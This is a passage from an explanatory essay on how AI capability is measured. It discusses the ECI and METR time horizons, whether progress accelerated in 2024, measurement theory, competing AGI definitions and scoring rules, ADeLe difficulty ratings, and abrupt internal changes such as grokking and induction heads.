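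Lewis argues against taking minutes literally by using the step from Claude Opus 4.5 to Claude Opus 4.6 as a test case. Their 50% horizons are 293 and 719 minutes, a gain of 426. If ability rises in proportion to the horizon, this one update was a larger advance than all the progress from the beginning of computing to Opus 4.5. Moving the zero point doesn't change this comparison, because the sizes of the steps stay the same. On 80% horizons, the update is still about 40% as large as all the progress before it.

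But this isn't a contradiction, because anything that keeps doubling adds as much in its latest doubling as in all its earlier history. The world's AI computing capacity doubles every seven months, and that doesn't seem absurd. The conclusion is hard to accept for ability only because people don't think Opus 4.6 was that large an improvement. Someone could answer that intuition compresses large differences, roughly as eyes and ears do with brightness and loudness. Lewis replies that the same reasoning would have to apply to people. A child who goes from times tables to a doctorate in mathematics would then have improved by many factors of ten, and an AI system could be a thousand times better than an average person at something and still be nowhere near the best human.

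He concludes that the ECI's straight line and METR's exponential are essentially one picture with different vertical axes. The arithmetic is simple. If the ECI rises by 15 points a year while the horizon doubles every four months, or three times a year, each doubling corresponds to 5 points. In symbols,

*h* = *h*<sub>0</sub> · 2<sup>(*E* − *E*<sub>0</sub>)/5</sup>

where *E* is a model's ECI, *h* is its horizon, and *E*<sub>0</sub> and *h*<sub>0</sub> are the values for some reference model. GPT-5 has an ECI of 150 and a horizon of 214 minutes, so Claude Fable 5, at 162.5, should have a horizon 2<sup>2.5</sup> or about 5.7 times as long, which is roughly 20 hours. The conversion works in both directions and doesn't show which axis, if either, is proportional to ability. A commenter under *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argued that straight-line progress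 in Elo or the ECI is exactly the same thing as exponential improvement. That is true of the odds of success, just as it is of strength at chess, but it leaves open whether the odds are the right measure of ability.

### Did progress speed up in 2024?

If two measures capture the same information, their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. This matters most for the claim that AI progress sped up in 2024. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated*, the best ECI score rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 points a year afterwards. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that growth in the ECI sped up by 90%, and that growth in METR's time horizons sped up by 40% from October 2024. Both changes came at about the time developers began releasing reasoning models and relying more on reinforcement learning, which trains a model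 by rewarding successful attempts.

In an April 2026 report, Epoch AI tested the finding more thoroughly using the ECI, METR's horizons, a set of mathematics benchmarks and WeirdML. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, all but WeirdML show strong evidence of acceleration. Epoch AI also cautions that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose answers are harder to check, and that few benchmarks cover a long enough range of models for the comparison. The slower early trend depends partly on its ECI estimates for models from before 2023, which are very uncertain.

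Lewis offers another explanation. Benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years, as Epoch AI's *Interpreting ECI* points out, so the index has to join old benchmarks to new ones. Many new benchmarks appeared from 2024 onwards, mostly on mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, just as companies released models that were good at these things. If the newer benchmarks measure a somewhat different mix of skills that improved faster, the index will show general ability speeding up even if the old mix kept improving at the same rate.

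As evidence, Lewis reports that benchmarks from 2024 onwards have about 1.5 times the discrimination of earlier ones in Epoch's fit, or about twice when he removes a mathematical penalty that pulls the estimates towards zero. High discrimination doesn't by itself create a false acceleration, because the formula divides by it when converting a gain in score into a gain in ability. But Lewis argues that one would expect higher discrimination if the newer tests had tilted the index towards the newer models' strengths.

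The other measures are loosely consistent with this explanation. WeirdML is a single benchmark with low discrimination, and it shows no acceleration. In the mathematics set, the only benchmark from before 2024 has 30% to 40% lower discrimination than the rest. Lewis thinks the change in speed may be smaller in this set than in the ECI, though he admits he may be seeing what he wants to see.

METR's test set combines tasks that take people a few seconds with the longer HCAST tasks. Progress appears to speed up when models have completed about a quarter of the set, close to where the short tasks run out. Longer tasks should separate models more sharply if they are chains of steps that must all succeed. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time completes a 20-step task 12% of the time, while one that is right 95% of the time completes it 36% of the time. Steady progress would therefore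 look slow on the short tasks and fast on the long ones. This difference in how sharply tasks separate models would also help explain why Opus 4.6's horizon shrank when Barry removed its failures on short tasks, since a single curve has to compromise between a shallow slope on short tasks and a steep one on long tasks.

Lewis calls the analysis ad hoc and far from conclusive. His cut at 2024 is arbitrary, and he looked up some benchmarks' release dates himself and may have made mistakes. More importantly, the same pattern would also appear if newer benchmarks discriminated better and the index corrected for it properly. Older benchmarks may get low discrimination estimates because most of the models tested on them are recent ones with scores near the ceiling. He didn't refit the index on earlier and later benchmarks separately, because with so little data the change in trend would probably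 be lost in noise whether or not it was real.

The two measures don't match perfectly, either. The ECI sped up by 90% in April and the logarithm of the horizon by 40% in October, but if they were exactly the same thing, both would have sped up by the same percentage at the same time. The difference may be noise, or it may reflect the ECI's wider range of subjects. Epoch has good evidence that scores on checkable mathematics and programming tasks began to rise faster, but much weaker evidence that general ability did, because the measures that agree use similar tasks and link old tests to new ones in a similar way. Vaintrob similarly argues that 20 benchmarks showing the same trend may amount to something like three independent pieces of evidence.

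### Is ability a quantity at all?

The objection is older than AI benchmarks. Lewis traces it to Joel Michell, an Australian psychologist who criticised his field for assuming that mental attributes are quantities. Michell argues that researchers should test whether an attribute has the structure of a quantity before asking how much of it someone has. Fitting a model that treats ability as a number doesn't test this, since the model will produce numbers whether or not ability is a quantity.

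People can test whether length is measurable by laying rods end to end and checking that the combined lengths behave like sums. They can't combine two mathematicians' abilities this way. In 1964 the psychologist Duncan Luce and the statistician John Tukey published a method that avoids this problem, **additive conjoint measurement**, which needs only the order of results that depend on two factors.

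Suppose a model's score on a benchmark depends only on the sum of the model's ability *a* and the benchmark's easiness *e*, and a higher sum always gives a higher score. Take three models and three benchmarks for which

*a*<sub>2</sub> + *e*<sub>1</sub> ≥ *a*<sub>1</sub> + *e*<sub>2</sub> and *a*<sub>3</sub> + *e*<sub>2</sub> ≥ *a*<sub>2</sub> + *e*<sub>3</sub>

Adding the two lines and cancelling what appears on both sides gives

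*a*<sub>3</sub> + *e*<sub>1</sub> ≥ *a*<sub>1</sub> + *e*<sub>3</sub>

A researcher can check the following condition by comparing pairs of scores in a table of results, without assigning any model a number for ability. If model 2 does at least as well on benchmark 1 as model 1 does on benchmark 2, and model 3 does at least as well on benchmark 2 as model 2 does on benchmark 3, then model 3 must do at least as well on benchmark 1 as model 1 does on benchmark 3. If it doesn't, no choice of numbers can make each score depend on the sum of the model's ability and the benchmark's easiness. If this condition and a few others hold throughout a rich enough table, suitable abilities and easinesses exist, and only their zero points and unit are a matter of choice. The order of scores across combinations of model and benchmark can therefore be enough to put ability on an interval scale.

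Another condition is that two benchmarks must have the same order of difficulty for every model. The ECI's estimates violate this condition. WeirdML and ARC-AGI have the same difficulty but different slopes, so a model with an ECI of 135 should score about 30% on WeirdML and 10% on ARC-AGI, while a model with an ECI of 155 should score about 68% and 88%. ARC-AGI is harder for the first model and easier for the second. The simplest test therefore doesn't support the ECI as a measurement of ability, but ability could still be a quantity, because ability and difficulty might combine by some rule other than addition.

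Researchers could try to choose benchmarks with the same slope. An extra unit of ability would then multiply the odds of success by the same factor on every question. Lewis accepts that such a scale would have real intervals, though researchers would need to confirm them on data they hadn't selected to fit. Even then, the scale would measure a tendency to answer benchmark questions correctly, and the second step, inferring general ability from that tendency, would be as uncertain as before.

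Michell also noticed that, oddly, a test can lose information about the distances between models as it improves. If each task were so precise that every model above a certain ability always succeeded and every model below it always failed, the results would show only which tasks each model had passed. Item response theory gets its intervals from the mixture of successes and failures near a model's limit, and perfectly precise tasks would eliminate that mixture. A defender can say that such tasks are worse measuring instruments, because a pass or a fail carries less information than a probability. Lewis thinks this may be right, but only if the failures reflect ability and not just noise.

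### What happened with temperature

Measuring temperature once posed similar problems. Mercury freezes and alcohol boils at temperatures people want to measure. The two liquids also expand slightly differently, so a mercury thermometer and an alcohol thermometer that agree at the freezing and boiling points of water disagree in between. Lewis cites *Inventing Temperature*, a history by the philosopher Hasok Chang, on how scientists solved these problems by alternately improving their instruments and their theories.

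In the 1840s the French physicist Victor Regnault tested thermometers without relying on a theory of heat. He compared thermometers of the same type with one another and distrusted any type whose instruments disagreed. AI researchers could do something similar by splitting a collection of benchmarks in half, building an index from each half, and checking whether both indexes show the same gaps between models. The Rosetta paper took a step in this direction by removing benchmarks at random, but it tested the overall rate of progress, not the individual gaps. Even if the two indexes agreed, they could share the same distortion.

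AI is in some ways easier to study than human psychology. Researchers can reset a model and test it again without tiring it, and can disable parts of it with fewer moral worries. Test loss also falls in a regular way as computation increases, and Lewis wonders whether effective compute might point towards a deeper theory, as ideal heat engines did for temperature. He is not very hopeful. Early thermometers nearly agreed, whereas time horizons and the ECI differ in the basic shape of their curves. AI also has few fixed points like freezing and boiling water, and people's intuitions differ much more about AI progress than about hot and cold.

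Even the modern temperature scale isn't the only one possible. A commenter under Lewis's essay noted that one could count the rise from 10 to 100 kelvin as equal to the rise from 100 to 1,000, and that a degree is much harder to remove near absolute zero than at room temperature. Scientists prefer the kelvin scale because it makes many physical laws simple at once. One could defend an AI scale in the same way, by choosing the one on which progress follows the simplest laws. This is reasonable and gives the ECI some support, since the logarithms of METR's horizons and of training computation both follow it fairly closely. But it would be easy to choose a scale that makes one past trend a straight line, and that would give little reason to expect the line to continue. Simplicity counts for more when it holds across several measures that nobody adjusted to fit one another. Even then, replacing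 logarithms with powers would often give laws almost as simple.

The people who build the measures may agree with much of this. One commenter told Lewis that basically everyone who works on them agrees with him. Epoch AI describes an ECI value on its own as "an abstract number" and provides a chart that converts it into expected benchmark scores, and METR has often warned against reading too much into its horizons. Lewis complains that readers treat such warnings as correction factors, which hardly matter on an exponential curve. If every horizon were ten times too long, a forecast based on a doubling every four months would move by only about 13 months. A correction factor can't resolve a doubt about whether ability is proportional to the horizon, because that doubt concerns the shape of the curve.

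### Money, months and prices

Vaintrob and Lewis suggest paying more attention to quantities whose units already mean something, such as usage, investment and what customers will pay. Axios (2026) reported in July that OpenAI and Anthropic together were on track for about $120 billion in revenue a year. Epoch AI's *An update on AI's most important number* treats the rapid growth of such revenue as important evidence about where AI is heading, and infers that AI has become substantially more useful within months.

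But revenue is an even looser guide to ability. Anthropic brings in about 60% of the two companies' total, which Axios attributes to its lead with corporate customers, but this doesn't imply that its models are 1.5 times as capable. Revenue might not even rank the two companies' models correctly, which benchmarks usually can. Other economic effects are also only loosely linked to ability. Lewis notes that when horizons were about one hour, METR found that AI made software engineers about 20% less productive. When horizons had grown to about five hours, it found, with many caveats, that AI made them about 20% more productive. Even with a good unit, extrapolation can mislead. As one commenter pointed out, if Anthropic's recent growth continued, its revenue would equal the rest of the world's output in about three years.

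Some useful measurements require only a ranking of ability, because they are expressed in units such as months, dollars or amounts of computation. If an open-weight model reaches a score eight months after a closed one did, the lag is still eight months if the scores are renumbered in the same order. Renumbering also doesn't change the price of reaching a given score or the amount of computation needed to match an older model. Vaintrob recommends benchmarks for these comparisons and for tracking milestones, such as whether a model can do a particular task yet. Benchmarks can show that a given level of performance has become ten times cheaper, even if nobody can say how much better the newest model is than the last.

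## The view that human level is a profile of abilities

People can't rank AI systems overall until they agree on which abilities to compare and how much each one counts. One system may be better at mathematics, for example, while another is better at remembering last week's conversation. Many researchers therefore describe ability as a profile, with a separate level for each of several abilities. Human level is also a profile in this view, and a system can pass the human level in one ability years before it does in another.

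Researchers call AI's profile jagged because it is far above human level in some areas and far below it in others. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) points out that a language model may solve extremely hard college mathematics problems but struggle with some basic arithmetic. People are uneven too, but their scores on different mental tests are correlated, so a single score describes a person better than it would describe an AI with a jagged profile.

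### Breadth and depth

"Levels of AGI", a 2023 paper by Google DeepMind researchers, was an early attempt to separate how well a system performs from the range of tasks it can do. It ranks performance on six levels, the lowest of which is "No AI". An "Emerging" system does as well as an unskilled person or slightly better. A "Competent" one matches at least the median skilled adult, an "Expert" one the 90th percentile and a "Virtuoso" one the 99th, while a "Superhuman" system outperforms everyone. The paper also classes each system as narrow or general. It rated AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, as a superhuman narrow system and ChatGPT as an emerging general one.

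Meredith Ringel Morris, who led the work, told Scientific American that people appreciate "a very practical, empirical definition". She and her colleagues judged systems by what they can do rather than how they do it. But they didn't give a fixed list of tasks, so two people could agree on the levels and still disagree about whether a system was general enough to count.

### Ten domains from human psychology

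In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) define an AGI as having at least the range of mental abilities that a well-educated adult has, and being at least as good at each. To make this measurable, they take their list of abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory of human intelligence, which psychologists built from more than a century of statistical work on mental tests. The theory places general intelligence at the top, broad abilities such as reasoning and memory below it, and more than 80 narrow abilities at the bottom. As *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) explains, one standard version has 16 broad abilities, and the definition of AGI leaves out six physical or sensory ones, such as smell and touch.

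That leaves material for ten domains, each worth 10 points.

| Domain | Example of a task | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Predict what happens when a glass bottle falls on concrete | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Find the typos in a passage | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Solve problems from arithmetic to calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Work out a hidden rule from examples | 0 | 7 |
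| Working memory | Add a number to a list, then reverse it | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Recall an address from earlier in the day | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Name many uses of a pencil, without inventing facts when asked about history | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | Recognise a shape after it turns | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing | Transcribe speech, repeat a rhythm | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Read, calculate and react quickly | 3 | 3 |
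| **Total** | | **27%** | **57%** |

Each domain has parts with fixed weights. In memory retrieval, for example, 6 points are for producing ideas fluently and 4 are for not making things up. Both models got 4 points for fluency and none for not making things up. The researchers describe the tasks and give examples instead of setting fixed questions, and they leave graders to use the best tests available at the time. This makes it harder for companies to train for the test, but it also lets two careful graders arrive at different totals.

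A straight line through the two totals would reach 100% in early 2029, but three of the ten domains didn't improve between GPT-4 and GPT-5. In August 2026, Hendrycks and colleagues' project page still gave scores only for these two models. The latest total therefore describes AI as it was in August 2025, and today's leading systems have no official score.

Hendrycks and colleagues argue that AI models often use strong abilities to make up for missing ones, which hides the gaps. They call these workarounds "capability contortions". A model that can't store new memories can reread a huge amount of text each time it answers, and a model that recalls facts incorrectly can look them up. Rereading takes a lot of computation and, they argue, fails when a task requires weeks of accumulated experience. They think people who mistake such workarounds for breadth will misjudge when AGI will arrive.

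### How the averaging rule changes the picture

The total is an arithmetic mean, and other ways of averaging give very different results. Suppose a system scores 80% in nine domains and 0% in the tenth. The arithmetic mean of the ten scores is 72%. The geometric mean, which is the tenth root of their product, is 0% because one score is zero. The table shows how the results change as the weak domain improves and the other nine stay at 80%.

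| Weak domain | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 72% | 0% | 0% |
| 1% | 72.1% | 52% | 1% |
| 10% | 73% | 65% | 10% |
| 80% | 80% | 80% | 80% |

The system's arithmetic mean is high from the start and rises only slightly when the weak domain goes from 0% to 1%, but its geometric mean jumps from zero to more than 50%. Two people who agree on every test result could therefore disagree about whether AGI arrives gradually or all at once, because they average the results differently.

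The sudden jump also depends on where the test's writers set its zero. If they add a few memory tasks that the system can pass, its memory score rises from 0% to 1% although the system hasn't changed. The geometric mean needs a true zero, in Stevens's sense, in every domain, and failing every task on a particular list isn't one. The arithmetic mean assumes that ten points in hearing are worth the same as ten points in mathematics, which nobody has shown.

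Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, combines these rules in a single formula. For *n* domains with scores *s*<sub>1</sub> to *s*<sub>*n*</sub>, it is

*M*<sub>*p*</sub> = ((*s*<sub>1</sub><sup>*p*</sup> + … + *s*<sub>*n*</sub><sup>*p*</sup>) / *n*)<sup>1/*p*</sup>

When *p* is 1, this is the arithmetic mean. As *p* approaches 0 it becomes the geometric mean, and as *p* falls without limit only the lowest score counts. Strong domains therefore compensate less for weak ones when *p* is lower. Fourati averages the results over every value of *p* from −1 to 1 and calls the outcome a measure of coherence.

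| | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| *p* = 1 (arithmetic) | 27% | 58% |
| *p* = 0.5 | 16% | 50% |
| *p* = 0 (geometric) | 0% | 16% |
| *p* = −0.5 | 0% | 0% |
| *p* = −1 (harmonic) | 0% | 0% |
| Coherence (average over *p*) | 7% | 24% |

Fourati starts from a total of 58% for GPT-5 instead of 57%, which makes little difference. GPT-5 scored zero in memory storage, so its geometric mean should be zero. Fourati gets 16% because he replaces every zero with one millionth to keep the formula from breaking down. Using one billionth would have given 8%, and one thousandth would have given 31%. The coherence score depends less on this choice, and would fall only from 24% to about 22% if he had kept the true zero.

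Coherence is still a severe measure. A system with full marks in nine domains and zero in the tenth would score 90% on the arithmetic mean but just under 40% on coherence. Fourati thinks this is right, because a system that completely lacks an essential ability isn't general. As support, he notes that GPT-5's coherence score of 24% is closer than its arithmetic mean of 58% to its results on ARC-AGI-2, a set of puzzles with unfamiliar rules, where two versions of the model scored about 10% and 18%. This is weak evidence, because those percentages depend on how hard the benchmark's makers chose to make it.

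The result also depends on how finely one divides ability. The domain scores are averages, and when Fourati applied a weighted geometric mean within each domain, GPT-5's reasoning score fell from 70% to 19% and its hearing score from 60% to about 1%. With enough subdivisions, nearly every system and many people would have a zero somewhere. A strict geometric mean would absurdly put a deaf person's general intelligence close to zero because they would score close to zero in hearing.

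For newer models, Fourati applied the formula to 17 published benchmarks, and Gemini 3 Pro got the highest coherence score, 67%. This score isn't comparable with GPT-5's, though it is nearly three times as high, because the tests were different and none of the 17 tests memory from one session to the next. Fourati warns that such a percentage doesn't measure progress towards AGI unless the tests cover every essential ability.

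How much one ability can make up for another depends on the work. Rereading substitutes fairly well for memory in an hour-long task but poorly in a job that builds on months of experience, so a high value of *p* suits the task and a low value suits the job. Hendrycks and colleagues compare a mind to an engine whose power is limited by its weakest part, which fits badly with their use of a plain average. They acknowledge that a system with no long-term memory storage could score 90% overall and still be severely limited, and they recommend publishing the profile along with the total.

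### Comparing machines with a sample of people

*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) doesn't combine abilities into a total score. Burnell, Yamamori and their colleagues, most of whom work at Google DeepMind, including Morris, say that earlier attempts such as the ten-domain definition don't cover all of human cognition and lack solid comparisons with human performance. They list eight basic faculties: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. Two further faculties, problem solving and social cognition, combine the others.

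The procedure has three stages:

1. Researchers give the system many tasks for each faculty, using private questions that an independent party has checked.
2. They give the same tasks, under the same conditions, to a representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school.
3. For each faculty, they work out what percentage of these people the system outperforms.

So far this is a plan, and the paper's profiles are hypothetical. The researchers say that learning, attention, metacognition and social cognition mostly lack good tests, and that they are developing new ones with academics.

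One of the hypothetical systems is above the human median on all ten faculties, which few people are. If the faculties were unrelated, only about one person in a thousand would be, since the chance is one in two for each faculty and 2<sup>10</sup> is 1,024. But human abilities are correlated. If scores follow bell curves and every pair of faculties has a correlation of 0.5, the share is exactly one in eleven. So "human level on everything" is a much higher standard than "as capable as a typical human", and forecasters should say which they mean.

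Percentiles rank people and machines on the same tasks, but they don't measure how much better one performs than another. A system that moves from the 98th percentile to the 99th may therefore have improved more than one that moves from the 50th to the 60th. Percentiles also can't distinguish between systems that outperform everyone in the sample.

The two lists of ten also differ in ways that affect the result. Speed is a tenth of the score in the ten-domain definition. Burnell and colleagues want researchers to measure it, but they don't count it as a faculty because it depends partly on hardware and networks. They would also test a system together with its built-in tools, because developers often don't disclose how a system works and its parts may not be separable. They concede that this makes a model's intelligence depend on the software around it, as if a person became more intelligent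 by picking up a calculator. Under this approach, a system would get credit for looking up facts it can't remember, whereas Hendrycks and colleagues would see the search tool as hiding a weakness.

### Rating the questions

A percentage score depends on how hard the test is. Zhou and colleagues try to remove this dependence by rating the difficulty of each question directly. Their system, ADeLe (annotated demand levels), rates each question on 18 dimensions. Eleven are general abilities, such as attention, verbal comprehension, logical reasoning and understanding other minds. Five are fields of knowledge. The other two are how unusual the question is and its volume, which is based on the logarithm of the time a competent person would need to answer it. A written guide describes the levels for each dimension, from 0 to "5 or above". A puzzle about where someone will look for a marble that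 another person has moved might be level 4 for understanding other minds and level 0 for reasoning about quantities.

They had GPT-4o rate 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks in this way. On a sample, its ratings correlated at 0.86 on average with the consensus of five people. To find a model's ability on a dimension, they keep only the questions on which no other dimension has a higher level. They then fit an S-shaped curve to the model's success rates, as METR does with task length, and read off the level at which the model succeeds half the time. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B scored 4.3 on knowledge of natural science.

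Llama answered 62% of those science questions correctly. Adding hundreds of copies of the hardest questions to the set would lower Llama's average to below 40%, but its success rate at each level would stay the same, and so would its ability of 4.3. Adding other models wouldn't change that ability either. The ECI is less steady in this respect because it estimates models and benchmarks together, so adding a new one can change the estimates for the others.

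The best evidence for the 18 dimensions is that they help predict results. The method uses a model's past results and a question's ratings to predict whether the model will answer correctly. In its summary of the work, which appeared in Nature in 2026, the ADeLe Team reports that, given one question that GPT-4o got right and one that it got wrong, the method rated the first as the more likely success 88% of the time, or 85% when it had seen no questions from the same tasks. Guessing would give 50%. The test used only text questions and covered 15 language models, the strongest being OpenAI's o1 from 2024, so it isn't clear how well the ratings would work for systems that act over hours or days.

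Statistical analyses of benchmark scores suggest that language models have only one to three underlying abilities. This could be true even if their abilities are jagged, though the ADeLe Team also considers the two claims inconsistent. The analyses measure how models differ from one another, and the team itself points out that they can't detect an ability that every model has or that every model lacks. Jaggedness describes how models compare with people. For example, GPT-4 and GPT-5 both scored zero on memory storage, so they don't differ from each other in that domain, but both differ greatly from a human. Models could therefore differ from one another along a single dimension and still share the same uneven strengths and weaknesses relative to people.

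### Levels that count people

ADeLe's levels come from written descriptions, so there is no guarantee that the step from 2 to 3 is as large as the step from 3 to 4, or that level 4 in attention is comparable to level 4 in comprehension. Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, propose to fix this by counting people. The level *L* of a question depends on the share *P* of the world's population who would answer it correctly:

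*P* = *B*<sup>−*L*</sup>, or equally *L* = −log<sub>*B*</sub> *P*

With a base *B* of 10, everyone would succeed at level 0, one person in ten at level 1, one in a hundred at level 2 and one in a thousand at level 3. If every dimension used the same base, success at level 3 would be equally rare in all of them.

Nobody has tested a representative sample of humanity, so the researchers asked language models to estimate how one would perform. They took questions with known human results, including some from the international school tests PISA and TIMSS, described the people who had taken them, and asked what share of the world's population would answer correctly. To check the method, they had the models predict a whole sample's results from those of one subgroup, such as women or younger people. On a set of reasoning puzzles, the predictions were off by 3 to 4 percentage points on average.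 On TIMSS, they were off by 12 to 16 points and correlated with the true results at 0.5 to 0.7. The subgroups' unadjusted results correlated with the true results at about 0.83, so the language models seem to have made the estimates worse on that test. Estimating results for the whole world from a sample of schoolchildren requires much more extrapolation than either check, and there are no true results to compare those estimates with.

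The researchers then tested whether ADeLe's existing levels match a base of 10 and found that they mostly don't. The fitted base was about 32 for volume, 17 for attention, 6.7 for metacognition, 5 for knowledge, and close to 1 for comprehension and spatial reasoning. Going from level 1 to level 4 would therefore make success nearly 5,000 times rarer in attention, about 130 times rarer in knowledge, and hardly rarer in comprehension. For understanding other minds, success became slightly more common at higher levels, probably because there were few questions at levels 3 and 4. An ability profile drawn with the original levels can therefore look lopsided or balanced only because of how people wrote the level descriptions.

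Romero and colleagues say that their recalibrated levels form ratio scales in Stevens's sense. This is formally correct, because level 0 always means that everyone succeeds, and changing the base only multiplies every level by a constant. But the levels measure how rare success is among people, which isn't the same as ability.

Height shows how rarity differs from amount, because it has an undisputed unit. If men's heights follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 7 cm, the tallest one in ten are at least 9 cm above average, the tallest one in a hundred at least 16 cm, the tallest one in a thousand nearly 22 cm and the tallest one in ten thousand about 26 cm. Each group is ten times rarer than the one before, but the steps in height shrink from 7 cm to 5 cm to 4 cm. Rarity can't be converted to centimetres without knowing the shape of the curve, and nobody knows that shape for mental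 abilities. Better schooling would also lower the level of many questions, because more people could answer them, without changing what it takes to answer them.

The scale also can't distinguish between tasks that no human can do, which is where forecasters of superhuman AI would most want to use it. About 8 billion people are alive, so the rarest possible success is one in 8 billion, or level 9.9 at base 10. The formula gives every harder task an infinite level. Up to that point, though, the levels are easy to interpret. "It can do things that one person in a thousand can do" is clearer than 57% or an ECI of 150, and it remains true whatever one thinks about units of ability.

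### Do human abilities fit machines?

Psychologists have good reason to treat working memory and processing speed as abilities in people, because they explain a lot about how people differ. Zhou and colleagues leave them out because they think they tell us little about AI systems, while the ten-domain definition gives them a fifth of the total score. GPT-4 and GPT-5 both got full marks for working memory in text, although GPT-5 can keep track of far longer documents. A test scaled to human ability can't measure that improvement, so it appears only in the reading score.

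*Definitional alignment before capability alignment (2026)* grants that the theory gives the definition a firm basis, because the people who defined AGI can't change the psychology to suit themselves. But they still choose how to adapt the human tests, weight the domains, treat memory and combine the scores. Hendrycks and colleagues agree that their weights are one option among many.

Moderate changes in the weights don't matter much. Dropping speed, as Google DeepMind's list does, would raise GPT-5's total from 57% to 60%. Doubling the weight of memory storage and reducing the other nine equally would lower it to 51%. Extreme weights could give any total from 0% to 100%, because GPT-5 scored 100% in mathematics and 0% in memory storage. No choice of weights could put GPT-4 ahead, because GPT-5 did at least as well in every domain, so the weights affect only the measured size of the improvement.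 They would matter more in comparing GPT-5 with an educated adult, who would probably do worse in mathematics and certainly better at storing memories.

Some critics suspect that the list is missing something. The LessWrong post *a bad definition of agi* describes a model that was told to make a change and then asked whether the change was a good idea. The model replied, in effect, that it absolutely wasn't. The writer compares this to a hairdresser who cuts your hair exactly as you asked and then tells you that it looks awful. The writer admits that it is hard to say what the model lacks, which makes the objection hard to test. Burnell and colleagues offer one possible answer by separating what a system can do from what it tends to do. The model could judge the change when asked, but it didn't volunteer the judgement. If that is what was missing, a system could get a perfect score for ability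 and still not speak up as people expect a competent colleague to.

### Surpassing people without a single scale

Some people conclude from all this that it makes no sense to talk about AI far beyond human level, because intelligence isn't one thing that a system can have more of. *Is “intelligence” a simple scalar quantity?*, from the website for Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, agrees that intelligence isn't a single quantity but disputes that conclusion. It argues that the same is true of animal intelligence, yet humans outdo chimpanzees by a wide margin, and that AI systems could outdo us by a similar margin even if they had limits and odd weaknesses.

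The logic is sound, because one profile can be higher than another on every ability without there being a common unit, as GPT-5's nearly is compared with GPT-4's. A system also wouldn't need to be better at everything to surpass people broadly. People have a large overall advantage over chimpanzees, even though chimpanzees are stronger climbers. But this comparison shows only that such a gap is possible. Humans can learn from one another and build on what they learned last year, and these abilities presumably account for much of our advantage. GPT-5 scored zero on storing new knowledge in the ten-domain profile. Someone who expects AI to surpass people broadly therefore has to argue either that developers will add this ability or that a system can compensate well enough with its other abilities.

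## Sudden jumps in machines, in test scores and in effects

A jump can happen inside a network during training, in its test scores or in its effects on the world, and a jump in one need not cause a jump in the others. So even if general intelligence is a threshold property, we may not see a jump when a machine acquires it, and seeing a jump does not establish that there is a threshold.

### Jumps inside the machine

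The clearest internal jumps come from very small networks. In *Grokking* (2022), Power, Burda and colleagues trained networks on arithmetic that wraps around like the hours on a clock. On a clock with 97 hours, 90 + 10 = 3. One experiment trained a network on half of all the division problems for this clock and tested it on the other half. Each number appeared as an arbitrary symbol, so nothing in the data indicated that 5 comes after 4. Within 1,000 training steps the network got nearly every training problem right, but it showed little sign of solving the others until about step 100,000, and it took close to a million steps to solve nearly all of them. The researchers called this late success **grokking**. The improvement was spread over most of the run, so the long delay before it is more remarkable than its speed.

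Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out what happens during the delay. Their network learned addition on a 113-hour clock from 30% of the 12,769 possible sums. They found that it turns each number into an angle, adds the angles, and gives each candidate answer *c* to the sum *a* + *b* a score made of terms of the form

cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*))

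where *w* is a multiple of 2π/113. This term reaches its maximum of 1 when *c* is correct. The network adds up five such waves with different values of *w*, which all peak at the right answer and largely cancel elsewhere.

Knowing this, the researchers could track the method as it formed. At each stage of training, they tested how well the network did with only the five waves and without them. For the first 1,400 passes through the data, the network memorised answers and didn't use the waves. Between 1,400 and 9,400 passes, it gradually switched to using the waves, although its error on unseen sums hardly changed. That error dropped suddenly only afterwards, as weight decay, a training rule that keeps shrinking the network's internal numbers, removed what remained of the memorised answers.

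This is a small example of what Ruthenis predicted, a mechanism that exists before behaviour changes. But this mechanism formed gradually, whereas a machine's ability to run any program is all or nothing. Nanda and colleagues also had to understand the finished method before they could measure progress towards it, and they couldn't predict when the jump would come.

But grokking isn't a sign of general ability. In *Omnigrok* (2022), Liu, Michaud and Tegmark made it appear in tasks with images, language and molecules, and made it disappear in arithmetic. In *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks* (2023), Miller, O'Neill and Bui found it even in linear regression, which fits a straight line to data.

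In large language models, it seems to happen piecemeal. Li, Fan and Zhou (2025), in *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?*, studied ten snapshots of a model with 7 billion parameters (adjustable numbers). The model memorised different groups of training text at different times, and its test results improved after a delay that was longer for harder material. Mathematics and coding required much more memorised text than common-sense questions. But the researchers grouped test questions by the snapshot from which the model's answers stayed correct. That made a leap in each group almost inevitable, so the delays are more informative than the leaps.

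The induction head, a component that continues patterns, is a better candidate for a general mechanism that appears suddenly. If "Zidane" followed "Zinedine" earlier in a text, an induction head finds that place when "Zinedine" appears again and makes "Zidane" a more likely next word. It can do this with words that never appeared together in training. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues found in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) that these components form during a short period early in training, in models of every size with more than one layer. Most of a model's ability to use earlier text to predict later text appears in the same period. When the researchers changed the network's design so that induction heads formed at a different time, the improvement came at that time too. Disabling the heads in small models removed much of the ability, but the evidence for large models is only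 correlational.

This skill is useful for almost any text and appears abruptly, which might encourage someone who believes in thresholds. But it also appears in models that nobody would call generally intelligent, and Ruthenis could describe an induction head as one more routine with blanks to fill.

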